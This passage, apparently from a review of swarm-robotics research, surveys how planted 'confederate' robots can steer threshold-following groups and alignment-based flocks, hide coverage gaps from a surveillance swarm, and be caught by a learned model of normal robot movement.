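*Spatial structure and information transfer in visual networks* (2021) points to another difficulty with sight. It compares groups whose members respond to whoever they can see with groups whose members respond to everyone within a fixed distance or to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. When members rely on sight, two neighbours of the same individual are less likely to be neighbours of each other. This hinders behaviour that spreads only when several neighbours have adopted it, because an individual is less likely to see several examples at once. The study sets thresholds as a proportion of neighbours, while the marks are based on a fixed number of robots, but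 both rules depend on seeing several examples.

The hand calculation leaves out the fact that marks can also stop. Granovetter describes a "reverse bandwagon", in which people leaving a crowd shrink it and cause others to stop. A straggling flock of marks could shrink the same way. If the mark with threshold 7 falls behind and sees only six fast robots, it stops, and a neighbour with threshold 6 that was counting it may stop next. Two confederates that stay near the front raise every nearby mark's count by two for as long as they remain in view.

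New simulations could easily test these explanations by recording how many marks ever began to follow, then widening the marks' field of view to see whether the lone leader succeeds. In the current results, a trial in which all twelve marks set off and then dropped away looks the same as one in which none moved.

### Losing the leader behind an obstacle

The large obstacle showed that the confederates depended on the leader. In many trials, it came between the confederates and the leader, and the arrow towards the leader disappeared. The confederates still had their arrows towards fast robots, but so did all the marks around them. The robots were all attracted to one another, and nothing drew them forwards. The group stalled behind the obstacle while the leader drove on to the goal.

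Pettinati and colleagues conclude that the deceivers failed in all three conditions with the large obstacle, since all three medians were zero. But the standard deviation was zero only when the leader had no confederates, which means no mark reached the goal in any of those ten trials. With one or two confederates, it was 0.478. Ten results with a median of zero can vary that much only if three or four of them are above one half, so the confederates brought most of the group past the obstacle in three or four trials out of ten. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance, but it gives little reason to think that confederates are useless around obstacles.

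Runs on real robots also had mixed results. Arkin's project slides show a leader, one confederate and three other robots in the Robotarium. The group stayed together when there was no obstacle. With an obstacle, it stayed together in one run and split in another. As in 2019, these runs were only demonstrations.

The obvious remedies are to make the confederates keep the leader in view or to tell them where the goal is. A confederate that knows the goal can keep going when the leader disappears, as the 2019 lures could. But it would have less need to stay close to the leader, and several robots heading independently for the same distant spot might reveal the destination.

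### How much the results can support

The main finding, that confederates help with a group that is hard to persuade, comes from 30 trials on open ground. The contrast between no deliveries and nearly complete success is too large to be due to chance. The evidence that the finding would apply to other groups is much weaker, because the hard-to-persuade group always had the same twelve thresholds, which formed a chain with no gaps. If every mark had a threshold of 4 or higher, a leader and two confederates would persuade none of them, since they make only three fast robots.

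The result also depends on the lek weight, which the researchers chose by hand. Of the two weights they tried, one made the confederates very effective and the other made them no better than having no confederates. A real deceiver would have to find a weight that worked without rerunning the encounter, and the right value would probably change with the size of the group, because each extra follower adds to the backward pull.

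The marks are also unusually easy to lead. They have no task of their own, so nothing competes with the pull of fast robots once the marks reach their thresholds. Suppose a mark were on patrol, with an arrow of length 1 towards its next checkpoint. With the ranges used above and a lek weight of 1, one fast robot 15 metres away would pull with a strength of 0.5, so the mark would drift off its route but keep making progress. Three such robots on the same side would pull with a strength of 1.5 and could draw it away. Giving marks a task would make small deceiving teams less effective, though a large moving crowd might still draw them away.

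The marks remember nothing beyond the ten steps of positions. This sometimes protects them, because a mark that remembered which way the group had been heading could continue around the obstacle and arrive where the deceiver wanted it. But a mark with a longer memory could also learn that following the red robot led nowhere last time, or that the blue robot always sets off just after the red one. The colours make such a record possible, but the simulated marks don't keep one.

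### Cleverer confederates are easier to detect

Pettinati and colleagues suggest that confederates could do better by watching how the marks move, predicting what they will do and coordinating with each other. For example, a confederate might drop back when the marks at the rear begin to slow, or move to where a hesitant mark can see it. But the researchers note that each behaviour the marks lack makes a confederate more different from them and gives the other side another chance to spoil the deception, so they kept their own confederates as simple as possible.

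The confederates that succeeded already differed from the marks in at least two ways. They set off on the leader's signal, before they had seen enough fast robots to justify setting off, and they responded less to the robots around them. If the group fell behind, a mark near the front would respond fully to the robots behind it and slow down or turn back, but a confederate with a low lek weight would tend to keep following the leader. The marks reached the goal because the confederates kept going, and an observer who knew the marks' program could look for this behavior.

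## Steering a flock that copies its neighbours' headings

The marks in the 2020 simulations did nothing until they had counted enough fast robots, but members of a flock that copies headings have no such threshold. Each one turns a little towards its neighbours' headings at every step, so a single confederate has some effect at once. That effect may build up until the whole flock has turned, or the flock may average it away.

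Most researchers who worked on this problem had benign aims, such as turning birds away from airports or calming a panicking crowd. They assumed the flock would treat the added agent as an ordinary member. A deceptive confederate relies on the same treatment, so their results apply to it too.

### The alignment model

In the alignment model, which Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995, n agents move across a plane at the same constant speed v. Agent i has a heading θ_i(t) at step t. Its neighbours are all the agents within a distance r of it, and it counts itself among them. At each step, it adds up its neighbours' velocity arrows and turns to face along the sum:

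θ_i(t + 1) = direction of the sum of (cos θ_j(t), sin θ_j(t)) over all neighbours j

It then moves a distance v in its new direction. All agents update at the same time. In the original model, each agent also adds a small random angle, but many later proofs leave this out.

Adding arrows is safer than averaging the angles as numbers. Headings of 350° and 10° are almost the same, but their numerical average is 180°, the opposite direction. Some mathematicians average the numbers because the equations are easier to solve, but the two rules can lead to different outcomes. *Soft Control on Collective Behavior of a Group of Autonomous Agents* (Han, Li and Guo, 2010) gives an example with six stationary agents at the corners of a hexagon whose sides have length r. Their headings, in order around the hexagon, are 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. Each agent sees only the agents on either side of it, one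 turned 60° to its left and the other 60° to its right. These differences cancel out, so no agent ever turns. If the agents averaged the numbers instead, they would come to agree on a heading.

A confederate's main advantage in such a flock is that it doesn't have to average its heading with its neighbours'. As in the earlier example, a confederate facing east turns a group of four facing north by 14° towards east in the first step. Because the confederate still faces east, the four keep turning, to 27°, then 38°, 48° and 56°. If the confederate had followed the rule, it would also have turned to 14° in the first step, and the group would have stayed there. By holding its heading, the confederate can turn the four almost to east, but only if they stay within range of it.

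### Sending the confederate to the worst agent

Han and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if the agents scattered. They called their approach "soft control" because it leaves the existing members' rule unchanged and only adds a new member. Like the lures in the 2019 experiment, their confederate knows the target, so it also does the leader's job.

In their problem, the target heading is 180° and every agent starts with a heading of at least 0° and less than 180°. The worst agent is the one with the smallest heading, which we can call θ_s. At every step, the confederate goes to the worst agent's exact position and shows it a heading turned by a fixed angle β towards the target:

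confederate's heading = θ_s + β if θ_s is at most 180° − β, and 180° otherwise.

Showing 180° from the start would not always work. If the worst agent and all its other neighbours face 0°, an arrow at 180° shortens the sum of the arrows without turning it. If the worst agent has no other neighbours, the two arrows cancel and the sum has no direction. An arrow at 90° avoids both problems by turning the agent towards 90°.

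Han and colleagues proved that this method brings every agent's heading arbitrarily close to the target. The theorem holds for any group of two or more, any speed, any range and any starting positions. It holds even at a range of zero, where the ordinary agents normally don't affect each other and the confederate turns them one at a time.

The proof tracks the gap Δ between the worst agent's heading and the target. All the headings, including the confederate's, lie between the worst heading and 180°. A sum of vectors always points within the range of directions they span, so no agent can turn to a heading worse than the current worst. The gap therefore never grows, and since it can't fall below zero, it must converge to a limit.

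Suppose that limit were greater than zero. Then the gap would always stay above some positive value ε. Han and colleagues show that while the gap is above ε, it shrinks by at least a fixed amount δ every n steps, where δ depends only on n, β and ε. The gap would therefore eventually fall below its limit, which is a contradiction, so the limit must be zero.

To find δ, they work out the least that the confederate can achieve. When it visits the worst agent, the most unhelpful arrangement is for all the other agents to be standing around that agent and facing the same way as it does. If the gap is at least β, the agent still turns by at least

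arctan(sin β / (n + cos β)).

At the next step, the confederate may have left. The agent is now ahead of its neighbours by some angle η, and they drag it back until it is ahead by only

arctan(sin η / (n − 1 + cos η)).

This is roughly η/n, but never zero. Meanwhile, the confederate visits another lagging agent. Within n steps it has visited them all, and even the first agent it visited has kept a tiny part, δ, of its turn.

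### What the theorem guarantees for 50 agents

With 50 agents and β = 90°, the sine is 1 and the cosine is 0, so the guaranteed first turn is arctan(1/50), or about 1.15°. This applies only while the worst agent is at least 90° from the target. Within 90°, the confederate shows the target itself, and the guaranteed turn shrinks as the gap closes.

A right angle is close to the best choice. For 50 agents, the formula for the first turn peaks at β = 91.1°. If β were 170°, the confederate's arrow would point almost directly against the others and the guaranteed turn would be only 0.2°.

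In the worst case, the agent keeps about a fiftieth of its lead at each later step. The 1.15° lead shrinks to 0.023° after the second step and to about 10⁻⁸⁵ radians after 50 steps. A flock that improved only at this rate would need more than 10⁸⁶ steps to turn through a right angle. The theorem therefore guarantees that the flock will eventually complete the turn, but gives no useful limit on how long that will take.

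Actual runs should be much faster, because the worst case assumes that every agent the confederate visits is surrounded by all the others and that none of them has made any progress. In one simulation by Han and colleagues, with 50 agents and β = 90°, the flock started with random headings and turned to the target heading.

The theorem also covers only headings. Fu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Influencing Flock Formation in Low-Density Settings* (2018) that a confederate that corrects agents one at a time often leaves them all facing the same way but out of contact with each other. That might be enough to clear birds from a runway, but a deceiver who wants to gather a robot team in one yard would need more, since robots that start far apart and travel in parallel stay far apart.

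### A confederate that has to travel

The confederate in this theorem can jump from one edge of the flock to the opposite edge in a single step, which no robot can do. Genter, Zhang and Stone (2015) did not allow this "teleporting" in *Determining Placements of Influencing Agents in a Flock*.

*Nondestructive Intervention to Multi-Agent Systems through an Intelligent Agent* (Han and Wang, 2013), a later paper by the soft control paper's lead author and a colleague, gives a further reason why jumping matters. A confederate that has to travel between agents must sometimes fly away from the target direction to reach the next one, and any agent it passes on the way will copy the wrong heading. Merely slowing the old confederate down would therefore make it undo some of its own work.

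Their new confederate must influence every agent, directly or through others, within each fixed period of time. It must also face the target direction whenever any agent is within range of it.

The simplest route that obeys both rules is a wide loop. The confederate flies through the flock in the target direction and out at the front. Once clear of everyone, it turns round, flies back outside the flock and comes in again from behind. It stays beside its chosen agent for a few steps, until that agent faces nearly the right way. Han and Wang also wrote a procedure for finding shortcuts through gaps in the flock that keep the confederate more than the distance r from every agent while it faces the wrong way. For its next agent, the confederate usually picks the one moving away from the group fastest, because that one will soon be the hardest to catch.

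Han and Wang prove that if the confederate keeps to its two rules, the headings converge on the target exponentially fast, and all the agents stay inside a circle of fixed size that moves with them. The confederate therefore needs only a limited speed to keep making its rounds, each of which would take longer than the last if the flock kept spreading. It must still be faster than the flock to catch an agent that is flying away.

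### One clever confederate against several simple leaders

Han and Wang then ran simulations from 500 random starting arrangements for each combination of group size and top speed. One confederate always aligned the group, even at speeds far below the limit in the proof. When it was slow, small groups took longest because they were spread more thinly over the same starting area and broke into separate parts before it could reach them. When it was fast, it could prevent the group from breaking up, and larger groups took longer because it had more agents to visit.

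They compared this confederate with a simpler method, which scatters several leaders through the group at the start. Each leader faces the target and keeps flying straight forever. Adding more leaders improved the alignment, and the method worked better in dense groups. In sparse groups, many agents flew out of the leaders' range and never came back, so the final alignment was poor. The single confederate aligned the whole group in every case.

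Adding small random errors to every heading made the difference clearer. Groups with fixed leaders steadily lost their alignment because agents that strayed out of range never returned. The confederate could go after these agents, so its group stayed well aligned. With large errors, neither method did better than leaving the group alone. The agents drifted so far apart that a confederate with limited speed couldn't reach them all.

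Han and Wang attribute the confederate's success to feedback, because it watches where the agents are and reacts. But the confederate also flew faster than the flock, while the leaders flew at the same speed as everyone else, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have done with feedback alone. Its speed and loops would also make it easy to spot, since an ordinary member never overtakes the flock and circles round to the back.

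### Larger groups and smaller minorities

The guaranteed first turn shrinks as the group grows, which suggests that large groups are harder to lead. Couzin and colleagues (2005) simulated animal groups in which a few individuals knew the direction to a resource. In apparent contrast, larger groups needed a smaller share of informed individuals to guide them.

These results are compatible. The proof assumes that every agent crowds round the one being visited, so a group of 5,000 would offer a hundred times as much resistance as a group of 50. In practice, an agent averages over only the neighbours within its range, however large the group is. Agents that have turned also help to turn their neighbours, so in a large group the agents turn many of the others themselves.

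Couzin found that a larger group needs a smaller share of informed members, but that share can still be a larger number. If a group of 50 needed 10 per cent and a group of 400 needed 5 per cent, the number of informed members would rise from 5 to 20. A deceiver has to pay for each robot, so a big team wouldn't necessarily be cheaper to mislead than a small one.

### Spread out or side by side

A deceiver with several confederates has to decide whether to keep them together. Wang and Han (2018), in *How does the interaction radius affect the performance of intervention*, tested this on groups that had already agreed on a heading. In one set-up, they added 25 confederates to 225 ordinary agents in a 15-by-15-unit square. An agent that left one side reappeared on the opposite side.

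Confederates that never changed their heading worked better spread out than bunched together. When bunched, they quickly turned the agents around them, but their influence took a long time to reach the far side of the flock. Twenty-five bunched confederates turned the flock faster than one did, but not 25 times as fast.

Wang and Han also tried confederates that started with a chosen heading and then followed the same averaging rule as the other agents. These worked better bunched together than spread out. Bunched confederates kept averaging over each other's headings, so they held their own for longer and turned their neighbours further, while a confederate with only ordinary agents around it lost its heading within a few steps. When agents could see only a short distance, 25 of these confederates together shifted the group more than 25 times as much as one did.

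The rule-following confederates are the better disguised of the two. After the first step, they follow the update rule exactly, so an observer checking each agent's turns against the rule would find almost nothing wrong. The only difference in these simulations was that the ordinary agents made small random errors and the confederates did not. But following the rule gives the deceiver less control, because the group settles somewhere between its old heading and the confederates' starting heading, and they can't turn it any further.

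A wider sensing range lets each confederate reach more agents but weakens its effect on each one, because every agent averages over more neighbours. With one agent per square unit, an agent with a range of 1 unit sees about three others, and a confederate heading at right angles to them turns it by about 18° in the first step. With a range of 2 units, it sees about 13 others and turns by less than 5°. When stubborn confederates were bunched together, the extra reach mattered more, so a wider range sped up the turn. When rule-following confederates were bunched together, a shorter range worked better because fewer outsiders diluted their agreement. When the confederates were spread out, the range made little difference.

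### Influencing agents

At the University of Texas at Austin, Katie Genter and Peter Stone studied what they called influencing agents. In their main example, a few robotic birds join a flock flying towards an airport or wind farm to lead it away. The real birds would take the robots for members of the flock. Unlike Han, who wanted to show that the flock would turn eventually, Genter and Stone wanted it to turn quickly and without losing any birds.

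Genter (2017), in *Fly with Me*, compared five ways for an influencing agent to choose its heading:

- Face the target at all times.
- Add up the neighbours' arrows and choose the heading that would bring the total round to the target.
- Look one step ahead. The agent tries 50 possible headings, predicts how each would turn its neighbours and picks the one that leaves them closest to the target.
- Look two steps ahead in the same way.
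- Pair up with another influencing agent that shares some of the same neighbours, and choose both headings together.

The agents moved about a square of 150 by 150 units with joined edges, starting from random positions and headings. The table gives the average number of steps, over 50 trials, before the flock faced the target. The flock sizes include the influencing agents.

| Behaviour | 200 agents, 10 influencing | 200 agents, 20 influencing | 200 agents, 40 influencing | 100 agents, 10 influencing | 300 agents, 30 influencing |
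|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the target | 68 | 34 | 16 | 66 | 26 |
| Correct the neighbours' total | 70 | 36 | 16 | 68 | 27 |
| Look one step ahead | 49 | 26 | 12 | 58 | 18 |
| Look two steps ahead | 49 | 25 | 12 | 58 | 18 |
| Work in pairs | 50 | 25 | 12 | 57 | 18 |

Looking ahead helped because an influencing agent can bring its neighbours round to the target heading sooner by exaggerating its own turn. Suppose a bird averages the headings of four neighbours facing north and one influencing agent, and the target is 30° east of north. If the influencing agent faces the target, the bird turns about 6°. If the agent faces due east, the bird turns 14°. An agent that predicts the result of each heading can therefore choose one past the target. An averaging rule that discards outlying values would make this less effective.

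Looking two steps ahead or working in pairs required far more computation and saved at most one step, so Genter used the one-step method in her later experiments. In the flock of 100, that method was not significantly better than facing the target. She suggests that the agents were spread too thinly to have much effect on one another.

The table also lends some support to Couzin's finding. Using the one-step method, 10 influencing agents turned 190 others in 49 steps but took 58 steps to turn 90 others. The influencing agents were a smaller share of the larger flock, yet they turned it faster. But the area was the same, so the larger flock was also denser, which may explain the whole difference.

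Genter then had 20 influencing agents take a flock of 200 through four right-angled turns in open space, as if round an obstacle. Here the choice of method hardly mattered. With 30 steps for each turn, the one-step method averaged 1,236.5 steps and facing the target averaged 1,242.3, against a minimum possible of 1,215. Each method lost no birds in 99 of its 100 trials.

She also tried the course with one influencing agent in the flock of 200. When each bird's range was a circle 2,000 units across, the agent completed all 100 runs without losing a bird. The field measured only 300 by 300, so every bird could always see the agent. This fits the example of the stubborn confederate facing east. One agent can lead a large flock if every bird keeps it in view, but staying in view is difficult in practice.

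### Where to put them

In open space, birds that fly out of range may never rejoin the flock, so the starting positions of the influencing agents matter. Genter and colleagues tried placing them at random, on an even grid, around the border of the flock, and at points chosen by studying who could influence whom.

In this last method, graph placement, a program links every two birds within range of each other. It then checks every set of positions for the influencing agents, where each position is either next to a bird or midway between two birds. It picks the set that leaves the fewest birds without a chain of links to an influencing agent.

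In flocks with ten ordinary birds, graph placement lost fewer of them than random, grid or border placement did. With ten influencing agents, it lost none in 100 trials. Grid and border placement both beat random placement when there were more than two influencing agents. With only two, border placement leaves large gaps, and in a flock of 50 it did worse than random placement.

Graph placement becomes slow for large flocks because it has to check so many sets of positions. Ten birds give up to 55 possible positions, and so up to about 341,000 ways to place four influencing agents. Fifty birds give up to 1,275 positions and about 110 billion ways. Genter's calculation took about one second on average for four influencing agents and ten birds, but her computer could not complete it for 50 birds. Genter and Stone (2016), in *Adding Influencing Agents to a Flock*, saved time by using the graph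 method for only some of the positions and taking the rest from a grid. With five influencing agents and 15 birds, the full graph method took 3.11 minutes. Using it for four positions took 19.4 seconds, and using it for two took 2.5 seconds.

Genter later found a better compromise by using ordinary clustering software to sort the birds into as many groups as there were influencing agents, then placing one agent in each group. This took less than a fifth of a second for four agents and 50 birds. In small flocks with six or eight influencing agents, two of the clustering methods lost fewer birds than graph placement. Graph placement was still the best method with only two agents, because it accounted for how their influence would spread from bird to bird.

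A deceiver could use the same methods to choose where to place confederates, but would need to know where every member of the team was. Someone would also have to get the confederates into position.

### Getting into a moving flock

An influencing agent starts to influence birds as soon as they can see it, even before it reaches its position. Genter and colleagues sent five influencing agents from one corner of a flock to positions among 45 birds. When the agents flew at the same speed as the birds, they pushed the birds ahead of them and lost the entire flock in most trials. They would have done better to steer from the corner.

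Genter and colleagues tried agents that flew at two to five times the birds' speed. Faster agents lost fewer birds because they spent less time flying through the flock in the wrong direction. Grid positions now worked better than border positions, since agents bound for the far border had to cross the whole flock. Starting the agents from two opposite corners also helped, because it reduced these crossings. Han and Wang's confederate avoids leading others the wrong way by facing the target whenever any of them are near.

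Another solution is to place the influencing agents ahead of the flock. Genter and Stone had them wait there for ten birds flying at right angles to the target heading. While they waited, the agents faced either the target heading or the birds' current heading. Matching the birds' heading usually lost fewer birds, and the advantage was significant with eight or ten influencing agents. Agents that faced the target heading turned the first arrivals before the rest caught up, which split the flock. With only two influencing agents, though, facing the target heading from the start worked better.

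Once all the influencing agents were in position, it made little difference whether they changed course immediately or over 100 or 200 steps. Flying in the flock's direction beforehand seems to have mattered more than turning gradually afterwards. But these agents hovered in place while they waited, which the birds in the model never do, so a deceiver using this method would be relying on its targets not to notice.

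### Follow first, steer later

The one-step method did best in Genter's crowded square, where an influencing agent that lost one group of neighbours soon met another. Fu and colleagues tested it in much emptier space. They put 300 ordinary agents and 50 influencing agents in a 1,000-by-1,000-unit square, again with joined edges. Each ordinary agent could see only 10 units away, so about one in ten started with another agent in range.

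The ranking of the methods reversed, and agents that simply faced the target now did much better than those that looked ahead or worked in pairs, wherever they started. A heading that turns the neighbours quickly usually points past the target, so an influencing agent that adopts it also flies away from them. Because it moves at the same speed as they do, it can't easily catch up. It may then spend many steps influencing nobody before it meets another group.

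Fu and colleagues therefore proposed "follow-then-influence". The influencing agents first behave like ordinary members, so they join the small flocks that form when agents happen to meet. Each one estimates how many ordinary agents are linked to it. When the total of these estimates passes a set number, the influencing agents all turn to an agreed heading. This brought half the ordinary agents to a common heading a couple of hundred steps sooner than any of the other methods.

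When Fu and colleagues had the influencing agents follow first and then look ahead or work in pairs, the flock took almost ten times as long as when the agents followed and then simply faced the agreed heading. The influencing agents had joined established groups, which were harder to turn, and flew out of them before they could turn them.

The result may not hold for a deceiver, who wants the flock to take a particular heading. The agreed heading was the average heading of the agents that the influencing agents were linked to when they stopped following. The other methods had to turn the flock to a heading fixed in advance, so part of the time saved may come from choosing an easier target. Fu and colleagues did not test whether following first is also faster when the heading is fixed in advance. They also report that, in preliminary tests in small, crowded spaces, the method was less effective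 than looking ahead.

In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues placed 300 ordinary agents in a circle with a radius of 500 units, surrounded by open space. Left alone, the agents formed small flocks that drifted apart, and most never merged. The researchers tried using influencing agents to lead the others away, and also to keep them near the centre by flying in circles or polygons. After 15,000 steps, influencing agents that led the flock away still had far more followers than those that tried to hold it in place. Agents in this model never slow down, so they stay in one area only if they are made to keep turning. A deceiver could use the alignment rule to send such a flock past a chosen place, but would find it much harder to keep it there.

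## Planted robots that hide gaps in a surveillance swarm

The confederates in the earlier experiments tried to steer a group to a chosen place or in a chosen direction. In *Exploiting Robotic Swarm Characteristics for Adversarial Subversion in Coverage Tasks*, Sanghvi, Nagavalli and Sycara used confederates to mislead a group about how well it was doing its job. Their target is a hostile swarm that watches an area. Gaps open in its coverage as the robots move, and the swarm normally finds and closes them. The deceiver slips in confederates, which the paper calls "moles", so that none of the swarm's own robots detects a gap.

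The Carnegie Mellon University researchers had military uses in mind. Swarm robots may cost only tens or hundreds of dollars each, so shooting them down can cost more than the swarm is worth. Confederates could instead spoil the surveillance while the enemy still thought its swarm was working.

### How a robot checks for gaps

Each robot can sense everything within a distance r and exchange messages over the same distance. A gap is any ground more than r from every robot. No single robot can see the whole area, so each one checks its own surroundings for gaps. Sanghvi and colleagues assume that each robot uses a test from *Localized algorithms for coverage boundary detection in wireless sensor networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Fang, 2007). The test needs messages only from immediate neighbours.

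The test uses the robot's Voronoi cell, which contains all the points nearer to that robot than to any other. To find the cell, the robot draws the perpendicular bisector of the line between itself and each neighbour. The cell is the area on the robot's side of every bisector.

The robot then measures the distance to each corner of the cell. The furthest point in the cell is always a corner, so if all the corners are within r, the robot can see its entire cell. If its range is 10 metres and one corner is 13 metres away, neither it nor any other robot can see that corner, because the others are all at least as far away. The robot therefore detects that it borders a gap.

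A swarm that finds a gap can repair it. *Distributed Harmonic-Covariance Feedback for Hole Closure in Planar Robot Swarms* (2026) describes a controller that locates gaps from the pattern of overlapping sensing ranges and moves the robots to close them. In a simulation, the controller closed two gaps within 10 seconds.

### How a confederate shrinks the cell

A confederate sends messages in the same format as the other robots, so its neighbours include it when they calculate their cells. Suppose a mark has a range of 10 metres and a confederate stops 8 metres to its east. The halfway line between them is 4 metres east of the mark, so the mark no longer checks the ground beyond that line. Any gap there lies in the confederate's cell, and the confederate doesn't report it.

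Three confederates can fool a robot that is otherwise alone. Without them, its cell is the whole plane, so it has a gap all the way round. If the confederates stand 8 metres away, evenly spaced around it, the lines halfway between the robot and each confederate form a triangle whose corners are also 8 metres away. The robot can see all three corners, so it finds no gap.

The robot's geometry is correct, just as the 2020 marks were right about how many fast robots they could see. Its mistake is treating the confederates as teammates that watch their own cells and would report a gap there.

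### How much one confederate can hide

The angle of a gap, as seen from a mark, is the range of directions in which the mark's cell extends beyond its sensing range. A confederate hides the widest angle by standing as close to the mark as it can. If every robot has a body of radius r_min, the centres of two robots can't be closer than 2·r_min, so the halfway line between the confederate and the mark can't be closer to the mark than r_min.

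That line crosses the edge of the mark's sensing range at two points. The mark, the nearest point on the line and either crossing point form a right-angled triangle. The side next to the mark has length r_min and the longest side has length r, so the angle at the mark is arccos(r_min/r). There is one such triangle on each side, so one confederate can hide a gap angle of up to

2·arccos(r_min/r).

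With r = 10 and r_min = 1, one small robot can hide a gap of 2·arccos(0.1), or about 169°, which is almost half the mark's horizon. From 10 metres away, it could hide only 120°.

The formula also shows why a lone robot needs three confederates. One confederate always hides less than 180°, so two can't hide 360°. In the model, r_min is at most half of r, so each confederate hides at least 120° and three are enough.

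In a connected swarm, every robot has at least one neighbour within range, which covers at least 120° of the circle around it. A single gap can therefore be no wider than 240°, and two confederates can hide it.

These limits apply to one mark at a time. A well-placed confederate shrinks the cells of several marks at once, so the total number of confederates can be much lower than three per mark. But the model sets no boundary on the area to be watched. Robots on the outer edge of the swarm always border unwatched ground, so the deceiver has to surround the swarm as well as hide the gaps inside it. A swarm that ignored everything beyond a fixed boundary might take fewer confederates to fool.

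### Choosing the positions

Finding the smallest set of confederates is a hard computing problem, even when the deceiver chooses from a fixed list of positions. Sanghvi and colleagues compared five methods that look for a reasonably small set:

| Method | How it chooses positions | Confederates needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scatter | Adds confederates at random near marks that border a gap, then removes any it can spare | Most | Up to 2.3 seconds |
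| Grid search | Scores positions around every gap by the total angle they would hide, and takes the best | Middling | Moderate |
| Randomised grid search | Picks one mark at random and finds a good position for hiding its gaps | About the same as grid search | A few seconds |
| Arc cover | Works along the edges of the gaps, linking each confederate's coverage to the last one's | Fewest | Under 2 minutes |
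| Greedy arc cover | Covers as much remaining edge as possible each time, without the link | Second most | Slowest |

The researchers ran each method in 500 simulated trials, on swarms of 10 to 100 robots with five body sizes. They reported only how many fewer confederates each method used than random scatter, not the totals. Arc cover always used the fewest. With the smallest bodies, it used about 21 fewer than random scatter on average when about 54 marks bordered a gap.

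Arc cover does well because it spreads confederates along the gap with little overlap. It places points along the exposed edges of the marks' sensing ranges and puts each confederate where it covers the most points. Each new confederate must also cover a point at the edge of the previous one's coverage.

The greedy method is the only one with a proven limit on how many extra confederates it uses. If one confederate can cover at most m points, the method uses at most ln(m) times the minimum number. This guarantee is weak, since with m = 200 it allows more than five times the minimum. In the trials, the greedy method did worse than every other method except random scatter.

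All five methods work from a snapshot of the swarm. The faster ones could update the positions as the marks move. Sanghvi's master's thesis, also from 2017, adds rules for steering the confederates in a moving scenario. The paper suggests bringing the confederates in from another altitude or, for a swarm on the sea surface, from underwater. This might avoid the trouble Genter's influencing agents had entering a flock from the side.

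Sanghvi and colleagues left defences to future work, so their simulations don't show how the attack would fare against a swarm that has any. The deceiver must know where every mark is and how far it can sense, and must build robots that use the swarm's message format. A headcount might reveal the attack, since an operator who sent out 50 robots and got replies from 80 would have good reason to investigate.

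### One member that takes over a region

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) studies a single confederate, called an "antagonist", that aims to be the only robot watching a particular spot. Once it is, it can leave anything that happens there unreported.

The robots in the swarm spread out over an area with fixed boundaries. Every three seconds, each robot broadcasts its position, works out its Voronoi cell, and heads for the centre of that cell. Each robot has to watch its own cell.

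Suppose two robots share a corridor 12 metres long. They settle 3 and 9 metres from the left end, and each watches half. A door at 7 metres is in the right-hand robot's half. The left-hand robot is a confederate and drives to the door. This moves the boundary between their cells to the right, and the honest robot moves towards the centre of its smaller cell. It settles at 10.3 metres, with the boundary at 8.7 metres, so only the confederate now watches the door. The confederate could also have stopped at 5 metres, which would have put the boundary at 7.3 metres, still beyond the door.

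The honest robot gives way because it treats the confederate as a teammate, so an open opponent has a harder time. In *Game-Theoretic Area Coverage Control with Cooperative-Adversarial Multi-Agent Systems*, Zheng, Pirani and Spinello (2026) modelled surveillance robots that treat their adversaries as a danger and move to cover them. The two sides ended up in either an endless chase or a stable arrangement, depending on how strongly each reacted to the other.

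### Recognising an abnormal move

Wenger and colleagues gave the confederate five ways to reach its target. The simplest was to drive straight there. In the "sneaky" version, it behaved normally until it was near its proper position and then crept towards the target in small steps. In two other versions, it headed for the centre of its cell, as a normal robot would, but gave more weight to ground near the target. One of these versions did so more aggressively than the other. The "spoofing" confederate drove straight to the target while broadcasting the positions of a normal robot. On arrival it broadcast its true position, so its teammates saw only one strange jump.

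The researchers modelled normal behaviour rather than listing suspicious behaviours, because a list would miss any trick that nobody had thought of. They simulated 350 tasks with only honest robots and collected about 37,000 moves. They then trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates how likely each possible move is. The estimate depends on the positions of the other robots and of the area's corners and edges, because a move that is normal in one place may be odd in another.

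They tried three ways of turning these estimates into a verdict on a robot:

- Flag it after one unlikely move. This caught many confederates but also many honest robots. If 5 per cent of normal moves look unlikely and a robot makes 20 independent moves, it has a 64 per cent chance of a false alarm.
- Flag it when it makes more unlikely moves than chance would explain. This often missed the spoofing confederate, which made only one.
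- Average the logarithms of the estimates for all its moves. An extremely unlikely move has a very low logarithm, so even one can pull the average down. A long series of slightly odd moves also lowers it.

The average worked best. In 1,000 simulated runs for each type of confederate, it caught at least 80 per cent of every type and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per cent of honest robots. In 206 trials with three to five real wheeled robots, it performed slightly worse, and the spoofing confederate sometimes escaped detection because the smaller area made its jump shorter.

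A 5 per cent false alarm rate is still a problem in a large team. With 19 honest robots and one confederate, about one honest robot would be flagged per run, so a flagged robot would be roughly as likely to be honest as not. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more confederates.

Some confederates escaped detection by behaving normally after a bad start. In one example, the method flagged an aggressive confederate, but the robot's later moves were normal enough to bring its average back above the threshold. Such a robot may also fail to reach its target. When Wenger and colleagues excluded these failures, detection of aggressive confederates rose from 88 to 96 per cent.

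Other confederates happened to start close to the target and could control it with nearly normal moves. Methods based on movement alone can do little about this. A deceiver who could choose which robot to hijack would pick one in that position.

A follow-up, *Data-Based Detection of Antagonistic Agents in a Robot Swarm* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2026), considers robots that guard a moving herd against poachers, who might hijack some of the robots. The detection method was no less effective when the swarm contained several confederates.

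The method might also detect some of the 2017 confederates, though neither team tested this. A robot pressed against a neighbour would look odd in a swarm whose members spread out, but one 8 metres away might not.

### Ignoring the confederate

Once the swarm had identified the confederate, the simplest response was to leave its position out of the calculation. In Wenger and colleagues' example, the remaining robots spread evenly over the whole area, one of them moved towards the confederate's target, and the swarm finished the task with one robot fewer. In the corridor, the honest robot would move to the middle and take responsibility for all 12 metres, including the door.

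This response also limits the harm from a false alarm. If the swarm ignores an honest robot, it loses a worker, but the others cover that robot's region as well as their own. Many false alarms would still leave each remaining robot with much more area to cover.

### Why anonymity helps and hurts

The rule that lets a confederate take over a region also makes the swarm hard to disable. Suppose three honest robots stand at 2, 6 and 10 metres in the corridor. If the middle one breaks down, the other two move to 3 and 9 metres and divide the corridor between them. If a replacement arrives, they make room for it, just as they would for a confederate. They don't need information about which robot has gone or where the new one came from, because any robot can do the work of any other.

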